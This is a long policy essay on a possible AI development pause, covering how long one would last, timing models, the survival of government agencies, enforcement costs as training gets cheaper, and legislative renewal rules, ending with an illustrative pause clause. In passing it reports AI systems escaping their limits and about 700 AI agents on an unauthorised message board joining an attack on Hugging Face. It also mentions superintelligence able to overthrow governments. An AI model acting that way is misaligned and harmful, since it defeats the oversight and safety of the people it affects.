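Patel's question bears on how long a pause would last as well as whether it is a good idea. If a pause has a task, people can check whether it is finished. Without one, officials can only ask whether AI still seems dangerous, and the answer will probably be yes as long as anyone is worried.

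Even when a pause is tied to a task, it matters whether outsiders can check that the task is complete. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). A government could test this by hiring skilled hackers to try to steal a model. But *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the proposal as a pause until both security and alignment are ready, where alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. No comparable test exists for alignment, so adding that condition could turn a pause of a year or two into one with no clear end.

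Other tasks would take a long time even if everything went well. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think people are not clever enough to solve alignment and should use a pause to enhance human intelligence. Carlsmith expects most forms of enhancement to take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop the methods and the enhanced people would then have to do the research. He would prefer that AI systems do most of the alignment research, which could be much faster, but a pause would have to let those systems keep running with enough computing power.

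These people could all vote for the same pause, and such a broad coalition would make it easier to start. They would find it harder to agree that the pause was over, because when one group's task was complete, the others would say that the work had hardly begun.

### What an overrun would cost

Bostrom's paper offers a way to compare the harm of an overrun with the benefit of the pause. His simplest model counts only the years that people alive today can expect to live. Without superintelligence, they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence arrives safely, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it arrives unsafely, everyone dies. Waiting makes a safe arrival more likely, but some people die during the wait.

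In this model, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ after it (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

Suppose that the risk starts at 50% and halves every year. Putting these illustrative numbers into the model gives the following results.

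| Delay | Average remaining years of life |
|---|---|
| None | 700 |
| 3.9 years (the best delay) | 1,231 |
| 10 years | 1,099 |
| 20 years | 865 |
| 30 years | 682 |
| Forever | 40 |

A four-year pause that overran to ten years would still be far better than no pause. It would have to last about 29 years to become worse than none, and a permanent halt would be a disaster by this measure.

With a starting risk of 5%, the best delay would be only about seven months, and a pause longer than about fifteen months would do more harm than good. People who disagree about whether an overrun would matter may therefore disagree about how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks the danger is great can accept a large risk of overrunning, as long as the pause ends eventually.

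In Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best course in the more detailed models is usually to move quickly until advanced systems exist, then pause for months or a few years before using them widely. Safety research should be most productive during that pause, because researchers would have the real system to study. In *Full speed ahead*, the critic Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing. In a note to the online version of his paper, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that other important factors would affect the best date.

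Carlsmith thinks leaving out future generations is a serious moral omission, and that Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. Carlsmith also puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. On those figures, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future people are given. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

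### A forecast in steps

A temporary pause would last for decades only if a government started one, the pause continued past its planned end, and it then survived for many more years. The table multiplies the chances of these three steps. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Assumption | A pause begins | It passes its planned end | It then lasts another 20 years | Chance of all three | Chance if a pause begins |
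|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 60% | 10% | 1.8% | 6% |
| A serious accident makes a pause likelier | 60% | 60% | 10% | 3.6% | 6% |
| Officials must certify safety | 30% | 90% | 10% | 2.7% | 9% |
| All the main rivals join | 30% | 60% | 40% | 7.2% | 24% |
| All three changes | 60% | 90% | 40% | 21.6% | 36% |

The last column matters most to someone deciding whether to support a pause, because the chance that a pause begins doesn't indicate what would happen to it afterwards. An overrun is already fairly likely in every row, so raising that probability changes the result only a little. The chance that the pause then lasts another twenty years could change much more.

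The chance that a pause would last long past its planned end depends on the pressure to end it each year. If it had a 10% chance of ending each year after that date, it would have about a 12% chance of lasting twenty more years. At 5% a year the figure would be 36%, and at 20% it would be about 1%. The pressure would probably change over time, though. If rivals outside the pause caught up after four years and the yearly chance of ending rose from 10% to 40%, the pause would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of lasting the full twenty years.

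The steps also affect one another. A frightening accident would make a pause more likely to begin and officials more afraid to lift it, so the figure in the last column of the second row is probably too low. Barnett's range of 10% to 50% can't be compared directly with any of these results because it covers delays of just over ten years and includes outright bans and strict regulation.

Even the 6% in the top row seems too high for a pause that only the United States observed, because China and others would keep working on AI. The 24% for a pause that all the main rivals joined is more defensible, though it depends on their being able to police both research and chips. In either case, a pause that depends on new rules seems likely to overrun by a year or more, because officials have been late in writing rules for much narrower fields.

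### How progress in 2026 changes the forecast

A pause is more likely to begin now than when Barnett wrote. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* calls a pause or slowdown "relatively likely". In November 2026 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on training the most advanced models (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). The attack on Hugging Face in July gave such calls more force. Tech Times UK reported that about 1,200 AI agents had used an unauthorised message board and that around 700 of them took part in the attack.

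These events also weaken one of Barnett's premises. In 2023 he thought the case for an AI catastrophe was mostly abstract, with little evidence from how real systems behaved. There is now much more evidence of systems escaping their limits. A long pause would therefore be easier to justify than he supposed, and if it lasted longer than planned, that might be because the danger remained.

Advanced AI also seems much closer. Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about 20%. If Christiano or Kokotajlo is right, a ten-year pause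 would mean holding back systems that companies already nearly know how to build, which would be much harder than delaying a distant technology.

Faster research would make a pause more likely to collapse and people more likely to fear lifting it. Kokotajlo thinks companies are close to automating AI research completely, and Carlsmith noted that this could speed up algorithmic improvement. Suppose the computing power needed for a given result halved every four months instead of every eight. A group with a tenth of the leader's computing power could then catch up in about 13 months, and after a two-year pause each chip could do the work of 64 chips at the start, instead of eight.

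The same automation could shorten a pause by speeding up the safety research that the pause was meant to make time for. This would depend on what the pause prohibited. If companies could still use their best existing models for that research, they might finish in a few years work that would take human researchers decades.

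## Would the body that enforces a pause keep its powers?

An agency that enforced an AI pause might well close within a few decades, but another agency would probably inherit most of its powers. How much this matters depends on what those powers were, and they might have had to grow a great deal if the pause had lasted more than a few years.

### How long government agencies live

In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman tested the common belief that government agencies last forever. He traced 175 agencies that existed within US executive departments in 1923 and found that only 27, or 15%, no longer existed in 1973.

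Lewis (2002) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Politics of Agency Termination*. He used the official US government manual to track 426 agencies created from 1946 onwards and found that 251 had ended by the end of 1997. His article gives this share as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

These percentages understate the gap, because many of Lewis's agencies were young. One that began in 1995 had only two years in which to close. Kaufman's agencies closed at a rate of about a third of 1% a year. Lewis's agencies existed for a combined total of about 6,500 years, and 251 of them closed, a rate of nearly 4% a year.

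Much of the difference comes from the choice of agencies. Kaufman compared two lists fifty years apart, so he missed every agency that the government created and closed in between. He also left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be less likely to survive.

Kaufman and Lewis also disagreed about what counts as an organisation's death. Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues note in *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?* that Kaufman counted an organisation as dead only when the boundary around its group of people had disappeared. Lewis also counted an agency as dead if its name, place in the government and functions had all changed, even if its staff carried on working.

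The high death rate of American agencies may not apply elsewhere. *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?* (Glor, 2013) summarises a German study which found that 140 federal agencies began between 1949 and 2006 and only 22 ended. The study counted an agency as dead if it vanished from a directory or changed its name and location at the same time, so a stricter definition of death doesn't obviously explain the low figure.

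Agencies created in a crisis are a closer comparison for an AI pause. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) studied the 63 federal organisations that began in Franklin Roosevelt's first term, during the Depression. About 54% lasted no more than 12 years, but 16 of the 63 still existed in 2007. The eight that gave relief to the poor and unemployed lasted 8 years on average, probably because mass unemployment ended, while the rest averaged 31 years.

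Eleven of the 63 had a sunset clause. Boin and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on how long they lasted, but eleven is too few to settle whether there is one. In the simpler of their two models, a sunset clause raised the risk of closure by about 80%, with a margin of error running from a 20% reduction to a fourfold increase.

Politics had a clearer effect. Lewis found that an agency's risk of closure was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president who was in office when the agency began. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action. Congress would probably have to pass a statute to give an agency the powers that a long AI pause needs, so that agency would start out less likely to close than most.

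The body that enforces a pause might also be unusually hard to judge. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk of closure was highest about five years after an agency began. Their explanation is that politicians learn about an agency mainly from its occasional failures, and wait to learn more before closing it because closure is expensive and hard to reverse. Five years without an AI disaster could mean that the agency was working or that there had been little danger.

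### What happens to the powers when an agency closes

Powers can outlast the agency that held them. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining functions. Lewis accepts that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once a law authorises it. Glor describes a larger study by Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood, who examined 2,245 organisational changes in the federal government from 1933 to 1982. In 49% of them one organisation succeeded another, and only 14% were outright terminations.

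The US Atomic Energy Commission is probably the nearest precedent for an AI enforcement agency. Congress created it in 1946 to control nuclear materials and made it a crime to disclose secret information about nuclear weapon design. A 1954 law let the commission license private reactors. Congress abolished it in 1974, largely because critics thought one body should not both promote and regulate nuclear power. This would count as a death under Lewis's definition, but the power to license and inspect reactors went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the secrecy law is still in force.

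A temporary agency can also pick up permanent work before its end date. The Federal Energy Administration grew out of the response to the 1973 Arab oil embargo and was due to expire on 30 June 1976. By then, according to Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (1976), Congress had put it in charge of programmes including an emergency oil stockpile, appliance labels and fuel efficiency standards for cars. The agency's officials had advocated most of these programmes. When they asked for more time, they could point to all the work the law required them to do.

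Congress extended the agency for another 18 months, less than half of what it wanted. The agency closed in 1977, slightly before that extension ran out, but its duties and powers continued under the new Department of Energy.

Washington Monthly thought the officials were exaggerating the danger of another embargo to keep themselves in business. But the officials had a better case than the magazine acknowledged, since a revolution in Iran set off a second oil crisis in 1979. In an AI pause, too, it could be hard to tell whether an agency's warnings came from self-interest or foresight.

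### Price controls and airport security

The US Office of Price Administration set prices and rationed goods during the Second World War, and few American agencies have interfered more with daily life. It had about 60,000 paid staff at its height and well over 200,000 volunteers. It closed within two years of Japan's surrender.

Congress had given the price controls an end date, so they would expire unless it kept renewing them. In June 1946 it passed an extension so weak that President Truman vetoed it, and the controls lapsed. Prices jumped, and Congress brought back a milder version in late July. Livestock producers then held back animals until the government lifted controls on meat in October. Voters blamed the administration for the shortages, and the Republicans won both houses of Congress in November. Truman dropped most of the remaining controls within days, and the agency closed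 in 1947.

Even then, a different agency took over rent control, which continued in some places into the 1950s. Congress also authorised new price controls during the Korean War, and another temporary agency ran them until 1953.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, has lasted much longer. Congress created it in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, to replace private screeners, and set no end date. In 2015 a leak revealed that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons or explosives past its staff in 67 out of 70 attempts. The agency's acting head lost his post, but the agency retrained its screeners and kept operating. A 2025 Senate bill to abolish it would have returned screening to private companies but created a new federal office to oversee them.

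Unlike terrorism, the war had a clear end. Price controls also had powerful opponents in farming and business, and needed regular votes to continue. Each passenger pays a small fee for the TSA and spends some time in a queue, and a politician who closed it would risk being blamed for the next hijacking.

An AI enforcement agency would face richer opponents than the TSA does, and they would fight hard against any power to stop their work. They might care less about inspections once the pause was over, since large companies can afford staff to deal with inspectors, and some might even welcome rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. Because the danger could return at any time, the agency would probably resemble the TSA more than the Office of Price Administration, unless its powers, like that office's, needed regular renewal.

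### Why enforcement might have to grow

Unlike most agencies, one that enforced an AI pause might have to watch more people every year just to keep the pause as strict as it was at the start.

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that AI training only a giant company can afford today will come within reach of smaller companies, and eventually of individuals. Researchers keep finding ways to train an AI system of a given ability with fewer operations, and the price of each operation falls as hardware improves. Barnett estimated that 10^24 operations cost roughly $1 million at the time, and thought that many might one day be enough to train an AI system as capable as a person. Once somebody had trained one, others could copy it cheaply.

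How quickly the problem grows depends mostly on how much efficiency improves each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates a gain of about sixfold a year. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a task that needs C operations today will need C/g^t operations after t years. The table applies this formula to a task that needs 10^26 operations at the start.

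| | Operations needed | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Cost at Barnett's 2023 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 | 32,000 | $100 million |
| After five years of twofold gains | 3 × 10^24 | 1,000 | $3 million |
| After five years of sixfold gains | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4 | $13,000 |

The chip numbers are based on 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, roughly what Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, achieves in training. If the price of computing also halves every two and a half years, the last figure in the table falls to about $3,000.

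At the start of a pause, only large companies and governments could run the forbidden training, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could keep a list of these sites and visit them all. After five years of twofold gains, they would also have to watch universities, medium-sized companies and customers who rent computing over the internet. That might mean thousands of organisations, but it would still be a job for a regulator, like inspecting factories or laboratories.

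Four chips would fit under a desk and use about as much power as an electric kettle. So after five years of sixfold gains, an agency that wanted to stop this training everywhere would have to watch small rented accounts and privately owned machines. In the United States, inspectors can enter some closely regulated businesses without a warrant, but they generally need one to search a home. They would need evidence to get a warrant, and gathering it might mean monitoring what people did with their computers.

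The legal limit would have to change too. Suppose a law banned training runs above 10^26 operations and the limit never fell. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, then after five years a legal run could achieve what once took almost 8,000 times as much computing. To prevent this, the legislature would have to keep lowering the limit or let the agency do so. An agency with that authority could extend its rules from large companies to hobbyists without another legislative vote.

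### How fast the problem would arrive

A pause would probably slow these gains, because researchers could run fewer large experiments. If the yearly gain fell from sixfold to twofold, after five years the agency would be watching owners of a thousand chips instead of owners of four. Some improvements also save much more computing power in very large training runs than in small ones, so a hobbyist might not get the full benefit.

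Barnett answers that much of the progress in methods comes from small experiments and published ideas, which a limit on large training runs wouldn't affect. Researchers could also use existing AI models to look for better methods. It would be risky to assume, when planning a pause, that progress would slow by as much as half.

Controlling the chip supply would help more, because the few companies that make the best chips depend on machines from one Dutch manufacturer, ASML. An agency could record each chip as it left the factory and require sellers to report who bought it. It would then need to supervise a handful of companies closely instead of searching for chips among millions of owners.

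This would work less well for chips already in private hands or for ordinary graphics cards. About two dozen of the best gaming cards of 2023 could finish the 1.3 × 10^22 operations in 90 days if their owner could link them efficiently. Barnett also doubted that restricting hardware would help for long. He thought that even if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive to produce, technical progress could bring the cost back to its old level within about a decade.

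The best reply to Barnett is that a short pause would end before any of this mattered. Even with sixfold gains each year, the task in the table would still need about 5,400 chips after one year and 900 after two. An eight-chip server could do it only after about four and a half years, or twelve years if the gains were twofold.

The kind of agency a pause needs therefore depends on how long the pause lasts. A two-year pause would need inspectors at data centres. If it were extended to five years, it might need surveillance of private computers, which nobody had proposed when it began. A supporter of the original pause could reasonably oppose the extension for this reason alone.

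### Would a long pause need a police state?

Barnett thought a pause of several decades would need a strong global regime, plausibly a police state, though he called this uncertain. The regime would have to stop countries from breaking the pause and also suppress research into better training methods, much of which consists of people writing papers and sharing ideas.

Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, also argued in the same 2023 debate that governments were unlikely to agree on a global pause, and that enforcing one would bring an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny. If only some countries paused, she expected illegal laboratories there to rent computing power abroad, and she thought those countries' governments might be tempted to go to war with countries that had not paused.

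The arithmetic supports Barnett's claim that a long pause would need more and more surveillance. But whether it would need a police state also depends on how much cheating is tolerable. Governments ban making dangerous drugs at home, catch some of the people who do it, and tolerate the rest. Someone who believes that a single illegal superintelligence would kill everyone can't accept such partial enforcement, and so has the strongest reason to want every computer watched. Someone who mainly fears what large companies and armies would do with AI could leave hobbyists alone, since a person with four chips can run only a limited number of copies of a system.

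One of Barnett's critics replied that people and governments would give up the pause before they accepted totalitarian surveillance. Barnett answered that such governments are not rare, since about 26% of the world's people live in what researchers call closed autocracies. He added that if the critic was right, a long pause would fail, and that this was also a reason not to seek one.

Both could be right about different countries. Voters in a democracy might insist on ending the pause when officials asked to monitor home computers. An autocracy that already monitors its citizens could start looking for AI training too, with little extra effort. Countries would then enforce the pause very unevenly, and it would probably collapse before a world government could form. A pause is therefore unlikely to produce a global police state, but some governments could still become more repressive while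 trying to keep it going.

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that a democracy can enforce a law restricting a dangerous technology for decades without becoming a police state. The United States has kept bomb designs secret by law since 1946, with mixed success. In 1979 the government went to court to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case when a newspaper published similar information. The leak did little harm because a bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes a large industrial effort to produce. Chips could be a similar obstacle in an AI pause as long as dangerous training needed thousands of them, but the comparison would no longer be reassuring once training needed only four.

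Barnett also worried that the habits of a police state would outlast the pause. His example was East Germany, where decades of communist rule still affect how people vote. But protesters occupied the offices of the East German secret police after the Berlin Wall fell, and the government dissolved the agency within months. East Germans could join a freer and richer country next door, an option people under a global regime would not have.

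### Which powers would end with the halt?

A law that imposed a pause would probably contain several powers, and only some of them would end with the pause. An order not to train systems above a certain size would lapse. Nobody could commit the crime of breaking the pause any more, though prosecutors could still pursue earlier offences. Inspections would also end if the law allowed them only to enforce the pause.

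Licensing is different because it usually replaces a halt. The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, for example, would give its new agency lasting powers to review and monitor advanced systems. After an AI pause expired, the same officials could still stop development by refusing every licence, without calling it a moratorium. Barnett thought much the same had happened to American nuclear power.

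Some of the agency's capacity would survive even if Congress repealed all of its powers. The agency would have records of who owned large numbers of chips and what they had used them for, and staff who knew how to find chips missing from those records. Another department could take over the records and hire the staff, much as the economic planners of the First World War returned to government in the Depression.

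A permanent power to inspect sites with thousands of chips would mainly affect a few dozen companies, which have the lawyers to challenge the agency in court. But a permanent power to monitor private computers would affect nearly everyone, and officials could easily use it to watch journalists or political opponents. The agency would probably not have this broader power at the start of a pause, but would acquire it later, as dangerous training became cheaper.

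The end of a long pause would be an especially bad time to take powers back. Wartime rationing was easy to give up because the shortages eased, but after ten years of an AI pause, the agency's reach would be at its widest and more people than ever would be able to train a dangerous system. Officials who wanted to keep their powers would have a better argument for them than when the pause began.

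## Which rules would make a pause end when it should?

Drafters can decide how many people must agree to extend a power and what happens if too few do, though they can't stop officials from wanting to keep it. Legal scholars have designed rules for extensions, mostly with terrorism and war in mind. Few of these rules have been tested in practice, and no country has applied them to a technology.

### Ackerman's rising thresholds

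Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, wanted governments to be able to act quickly after an attack like that of 11 September without keeping the extra powers for good. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, proposed that each extension of an emergency should need more votes than the last:

- The executive may act alone for a week, or for two weeks if the legislature is not in session.
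- A simple majority of legislators may then continue the emergency for two or three months.
- The next two months need 60% of the votes, and the two months after that need 70%.
- Every later extension of two months needs 80%.

An emergency would therefore need 80% support after about six or seven months. Ackerman thinks that few legislatures could keep that up unless the attacks continued.

The scheme also makes it easier for legislators to vote no. A legislator who has voted for the emergency twice has already shown that she takes the danger seriously, so she risks less blame for opposing a third extension. In Ackerman's example, the emergency ends even if the vote is 79 to 21 in favor of extending it. A government that will soon need opposition votes has a reason to use its powers gently.

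A government using emergency powers has a reason to hide its mistakes, so Ackerman would give opposition parties most of the seats on the oversight committees, with immediate access to every document. After an emergency lapsed, the threshold for declaring a new one would fall step by step, on the same timetable as it rose.

In *Self-Defeating Proposals*, Vermeule (2006) objects that Ackerman's account of politicians rules out his own remedy. If politicians are as prone to panic and opportunism as Ackerman says, it is hard to see why they would adopt or respect these limits. Ackerman answers that they could pass the rules in a calm period, though legislators then have more pressing things to do.

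High thresholds also do little when one party holds nearly all the seats. El Salvador's monthly renewals need a three-quarters vote, but the president's party and its allies have held more than three-quarters of the seats.

A stricter rule is an end date that nobody may extend. In the Roman Republic a dictator held emergency powers for six months at most, and the consul who appointed him could not appoint himself. Ackerman reports that about ninety dictators served over three centuries and none stayed past the limit. When Sulla and Julius Caesar revived the office in the first century BC, they ignored the limit.

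Poland's constitution allows a state of emergency to last ninety days, with one sixty-day extension. Ackerman objects that the emergency must then end even if the danger continues, which encourages officials to break the law. An AI pause that nobody could extend would have the same flaw.

### South Africa's 60% rule

South Africa's 1996 constitution, written after the apartheid government ruled for years under states of emergency, has a simpler version of rising thresholds. Section 37, as Acts Online reproduces it, lets a state of emergency last 21 days. The National Assembly may then extend it by up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of all members, and every later one needs 60%.

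Ackerman worried that 60% was too low, because the African National Congress had won 266 of the 400 seats. By the time of the pandemic it held 230, ten short of 60%, so it would have needed opposition votes to extend a state of emergency beyond a few months.

The government never needed those votes, because on 15 March 2020 it instead declared a national state of disaster under an ordinary law passed in 2002. A state of disaster lapses after three months, but a minister may extend it by a month at a time without a vote, and the minister did so more than twenty times. The last notice, Dlamini Zuma's *Extension of a National State of Disaster (COVID-19)* (2022), extended it to 15 April 2022, though the government ended it a few days early. Under section 37, the same two years would have taken eight votes in the Assembly, seven of them requiring 60% support.

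The government may not have been trying to avoid the Assembly. The Conversation explains that it chose the disaster law because a state of emergency requires a threat to the life of the nation. The disaster law also gives officials less freedom to override rights.

That difference decided *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs and Others* (2026). An opposition party argued that the disaster law was unconstitutional because it did not let Parliament reject the minister's regulations, and the Constitutional Court dismissed the case six to three. According to the court's *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2026), the majority reasoned that the government can set some rights aside in a state of emergency, but in a state of disaster it must still justify every restriction to the courts. The dissenting judges replied that court cases are slow and expensive,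 and that disaster regulations can restrict rights about as severely. Parliament may still pass an ordinary law giving itself a veto, but the constitution does not require it to.

Officials could prolong an AI pause outside its own rules in the same way. If renewal became difficult, they might refuse licences or use export controls, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026. The New York Review of Books similarly complained that Ackerman's plan would not stop officials from claiming extraordinary powers under other laws.

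### Making American emergencies lapse

The Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, stopped Congress from ending national emergencies without the president's consent. Officials had decided to let a former student, Jagdish Chadha, stay in the country, but the House of Representatives overruled them under a law that let either house do so alone. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the president, who may veto it. The ruling affected nearly 200 other laws, according to Lawfare's *The Supreme Court's Contribution to the Confrontation Over Emergency Powers*.

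Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a president and 34 senators can now keep an emergency going even if the other 66 senators and the entire House vote to end it. In February 2026 the House passed a resolution, *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025* (2026), to end an emergency that President Trump had used to impose tariffs on Canada. Before the 1983 ruling, a majority vote in the Senate would then have been enough to end it.

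The *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, would reverse the default by ending a new emergency after 30 days unless both houses approved it. An approved emergency would need fresh approval every year. Senators could not filibuster the vote. Members could approve some of the president's chosen powers and reject others. If Congress withheld approval, that president could not declare another emergency over the same circumstances for the rest of the term.

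Chip Roy, a Republican, and Steve Cohen, a Democrat, introduced the bill in August 2026. *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (Office of Steve Cohen, 2026) reports that an earlier version cleared a House committee in September 2024. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019) describes an even older version. The idea has therefore had support from both parties for years without becoming law.

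The bill would not affect most current emergencies, because it exempts those that rely only on the 1977 law behind most economic sanctions. It also would not have affected the June order against Anthropic's models, which did not depend on a declared emergency. To make an AI pause lapse by default, Congress would have to write that rule into the law creating the pause.

### The two errors

Making a pause lapse by default is not always safer. When legislators can't agree, a pause that lapses by default may end while the danger remains, whereas one that continues by default may outlast the danger.

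Suppose that the legislature is deadlocked on the day a pause is due to end. Let p be the chance that the danger remains, and measure costs in years of needless pause. Lifting the pause while the danger remains costs E. If the pause continued by default, it would last another n years before the deadlock broke. The expected costs of error are:

- if the pause lapses, p × E
- if the pause continues, (1 − p) × n

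The better default is the one with the lower expected cost. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| View | p | E | n | Cost if it lapses | Cost if it continues | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is probably safe | 5% | 20 | 5 | 1 | 4.75 | Lapse |
| Some danger, moderate harm | 20% | 20 | 5 | 4 | 4 | Either |
| Some danger, severe harm | 20% | 100 | 5 | 20 | 4 | Continue |
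| Some danger, severe harm, long deadlock | 20% | 100 | 50 | 20 | 40 | Lapse |
| AI is probably catastrophic, long deadlock | 50% | 1,000 | 50 | 500 | 25 | Continue |

Someone who thinks AI is probably safe wants the pause to lapse, while someone who expects a catastrophe wants it to continue, even if deadlock might then keep it in place for fifty years. People who agree on a 20% chance of danger can still disagree about the default because they differ on how bad the harm would be or how long the deadlock would last.

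The calculation uses one number, E, for the harm from lifting a pause too early. If legislators could quickly reimpose the pause and prevent most of that harm, E would be smaller and letting the pause lapse would look better. They could also choose a default between lapsing and continuing unchanged, in which the limit on training rises gradually while they are deadlocked.

### An illustrative pause clause

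This invented clause combines several of these rules. It assumes a national law that bans training runs above a set amount of computing.

1. The ban lasts two years. It then ends in stages under paragraph 5, unless the legislature renews it.
2. Within six months, the regulator must publish the tests that a system has to pass to show that larger training runs are safe. If a system passes, the stages begin early. If the regulator misses the deadline, they begin after one year.
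3. The legislature may renew the ban for one year at a time. The first renewal needs a majority in each house, the second 60%, the third 70%, and any later one 80%.
4. An independent panel reports whether a system has passed. Opposition parties choose most of its members, who serve one fixed term and may not work for the regulator or an AI company for five years afterwards.
5. When the stages begin, the limit triples at once, and it triples again every four months. After sixteen months there is no limit. The panel may delay one step, once, by up to four months.
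6. Inspectors may enter only sites with more than 1,000 AI chips. Their powers end six months after the limit does, and the regulator must then delete its records of who owns chips, except evidence in open court cases. Keeping the powers or the records takes a separate Act.
7. For two years after the ban ends, no official may use another law to stop the same training for the same reasons.

### Testing the clause

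Under paragraph 3, the length of the ban depends on how many legislators support it. If the same share of each house supported the ban throughout, it would last as follows before the stages began.

| Support in each house | Length of the ban |
|---|---|
| 45% | 2 years |
| 55% | 3 years |
| 65% | 4 years |
| 75% | 5 years |
| 85% | Until support falls below 80% |

Under the Senate's data-centre bill, by contrast, 45 senators could keep the moratorium in place indefinitely.

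The rising thresholds would also let just over a fifth of one house end the ban after five years, even if the danger were obvious. Ackerman could accept that risk because he was writing about terrorism, which he thinks does not threaten the survival of Western democracies. Many supporters of a pause think AI threatens everyone's survival, so they would have good reason to reject paragraph 3 as it stands. A compromise would keep the threshold at 60% after any year in which a system failed a published test, so that the threshold rose only when there was no new evidence of danger. But this would give a lot of power to whoever wrote the tests.

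A government that disliked the pause could abuse paragraph 2 by missing the deadline on purpose. But without a penalty for lateness, a slow regulator could leave developers with no way to end the ban early. A better rule would let the panel write the tests if the regulator failed to.

The panel's members would gain no money or office from a longer pause, but they could still fear blame for passing a system that later caused a disaster. This is a reason to let the legislature decide whether to renew the pause and have the panel report only test results.

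The stages in paragraph 5 are meant to make any jump in the size of training runs more gradual. Suppose legislators had lowered the limit eightfold during the ban to keep up with better training methods, while the largest run a company could afford had grown tenfold. Ending the ban in a single day would allow runs 80 times the lowered limit. With the stages, the limit would rise over a year to 3, 9, 27 and then 81 times that level.

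But four months is probably too short for each step. A training run that took 90 days would finish about a month before the next increase, which leaves little time to study the new system. Eight-month steps would allow more study, but developers would wait two years instead of one for the last increase.

Paragraph 6 deliberately gives inspectors no power to visit people with fewer than 1,000 chips. As training came to need fewer chips, more of these people could break the ban. Legislators would then have to choose openly between wider inspections and a weaker pause, instead of letting the regulator expand its own powers. The duty to delete records would be harder to enforce, because officials could keep copies without outsiders ever finding out.

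### What the clause cannot fix

If nobody can devise a test that distinguishes safe systems from dangerous ones, the clause would eventually end the ban without evidence that larger systems were safe, unless at least 80% of legislators kept renewing it. Removing the end date would avoid this, but could make the ban permanent.

Legislators may also ignore their own rules, as Congress did with its requirement to review national emergencies every six months. Ackerman notes that courts found no legal remedy for that failure. A pause that lapses when legislators do nothing is more likely to end when it should than one that relies on them to hold a review, but legislators could still change the rule. The *ARTICLE ONE Act* acknowledges that either house may change its own procedures at any time.

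Rising thresholds are especially weak in an ordinary statute. If a renewal won 65% of the votes but needed 70%, the same legislators could pass the ban again as a new law. Ackerman accepts that American courts are generally right to be sceptical of one Congress binding later ones to supermajorities. He defends his own scheme partly by arguing that the US Constitution allows detention without normal court review only in exceptional conditions. The Constitution sets no such condition on regulating a technology, so binding thresholds for an AI pause would probably need a constitutional amendment.

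Ackerman hopes legislators would be embarrassed to discard rules that an earlier legislature had adopted calmly to guard against panic. Embarrassment might restrain them after a narrow defeat in a quiet year, but it is much less likely to after an AI disaster. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks, and a frightened legislature could pass a new AI pause with no end date just as fast. Paragraph 7 would not prevent this, because it binds officials and not the legislature. At most, opponents could demand that the new law include the old clause in return for their votes.
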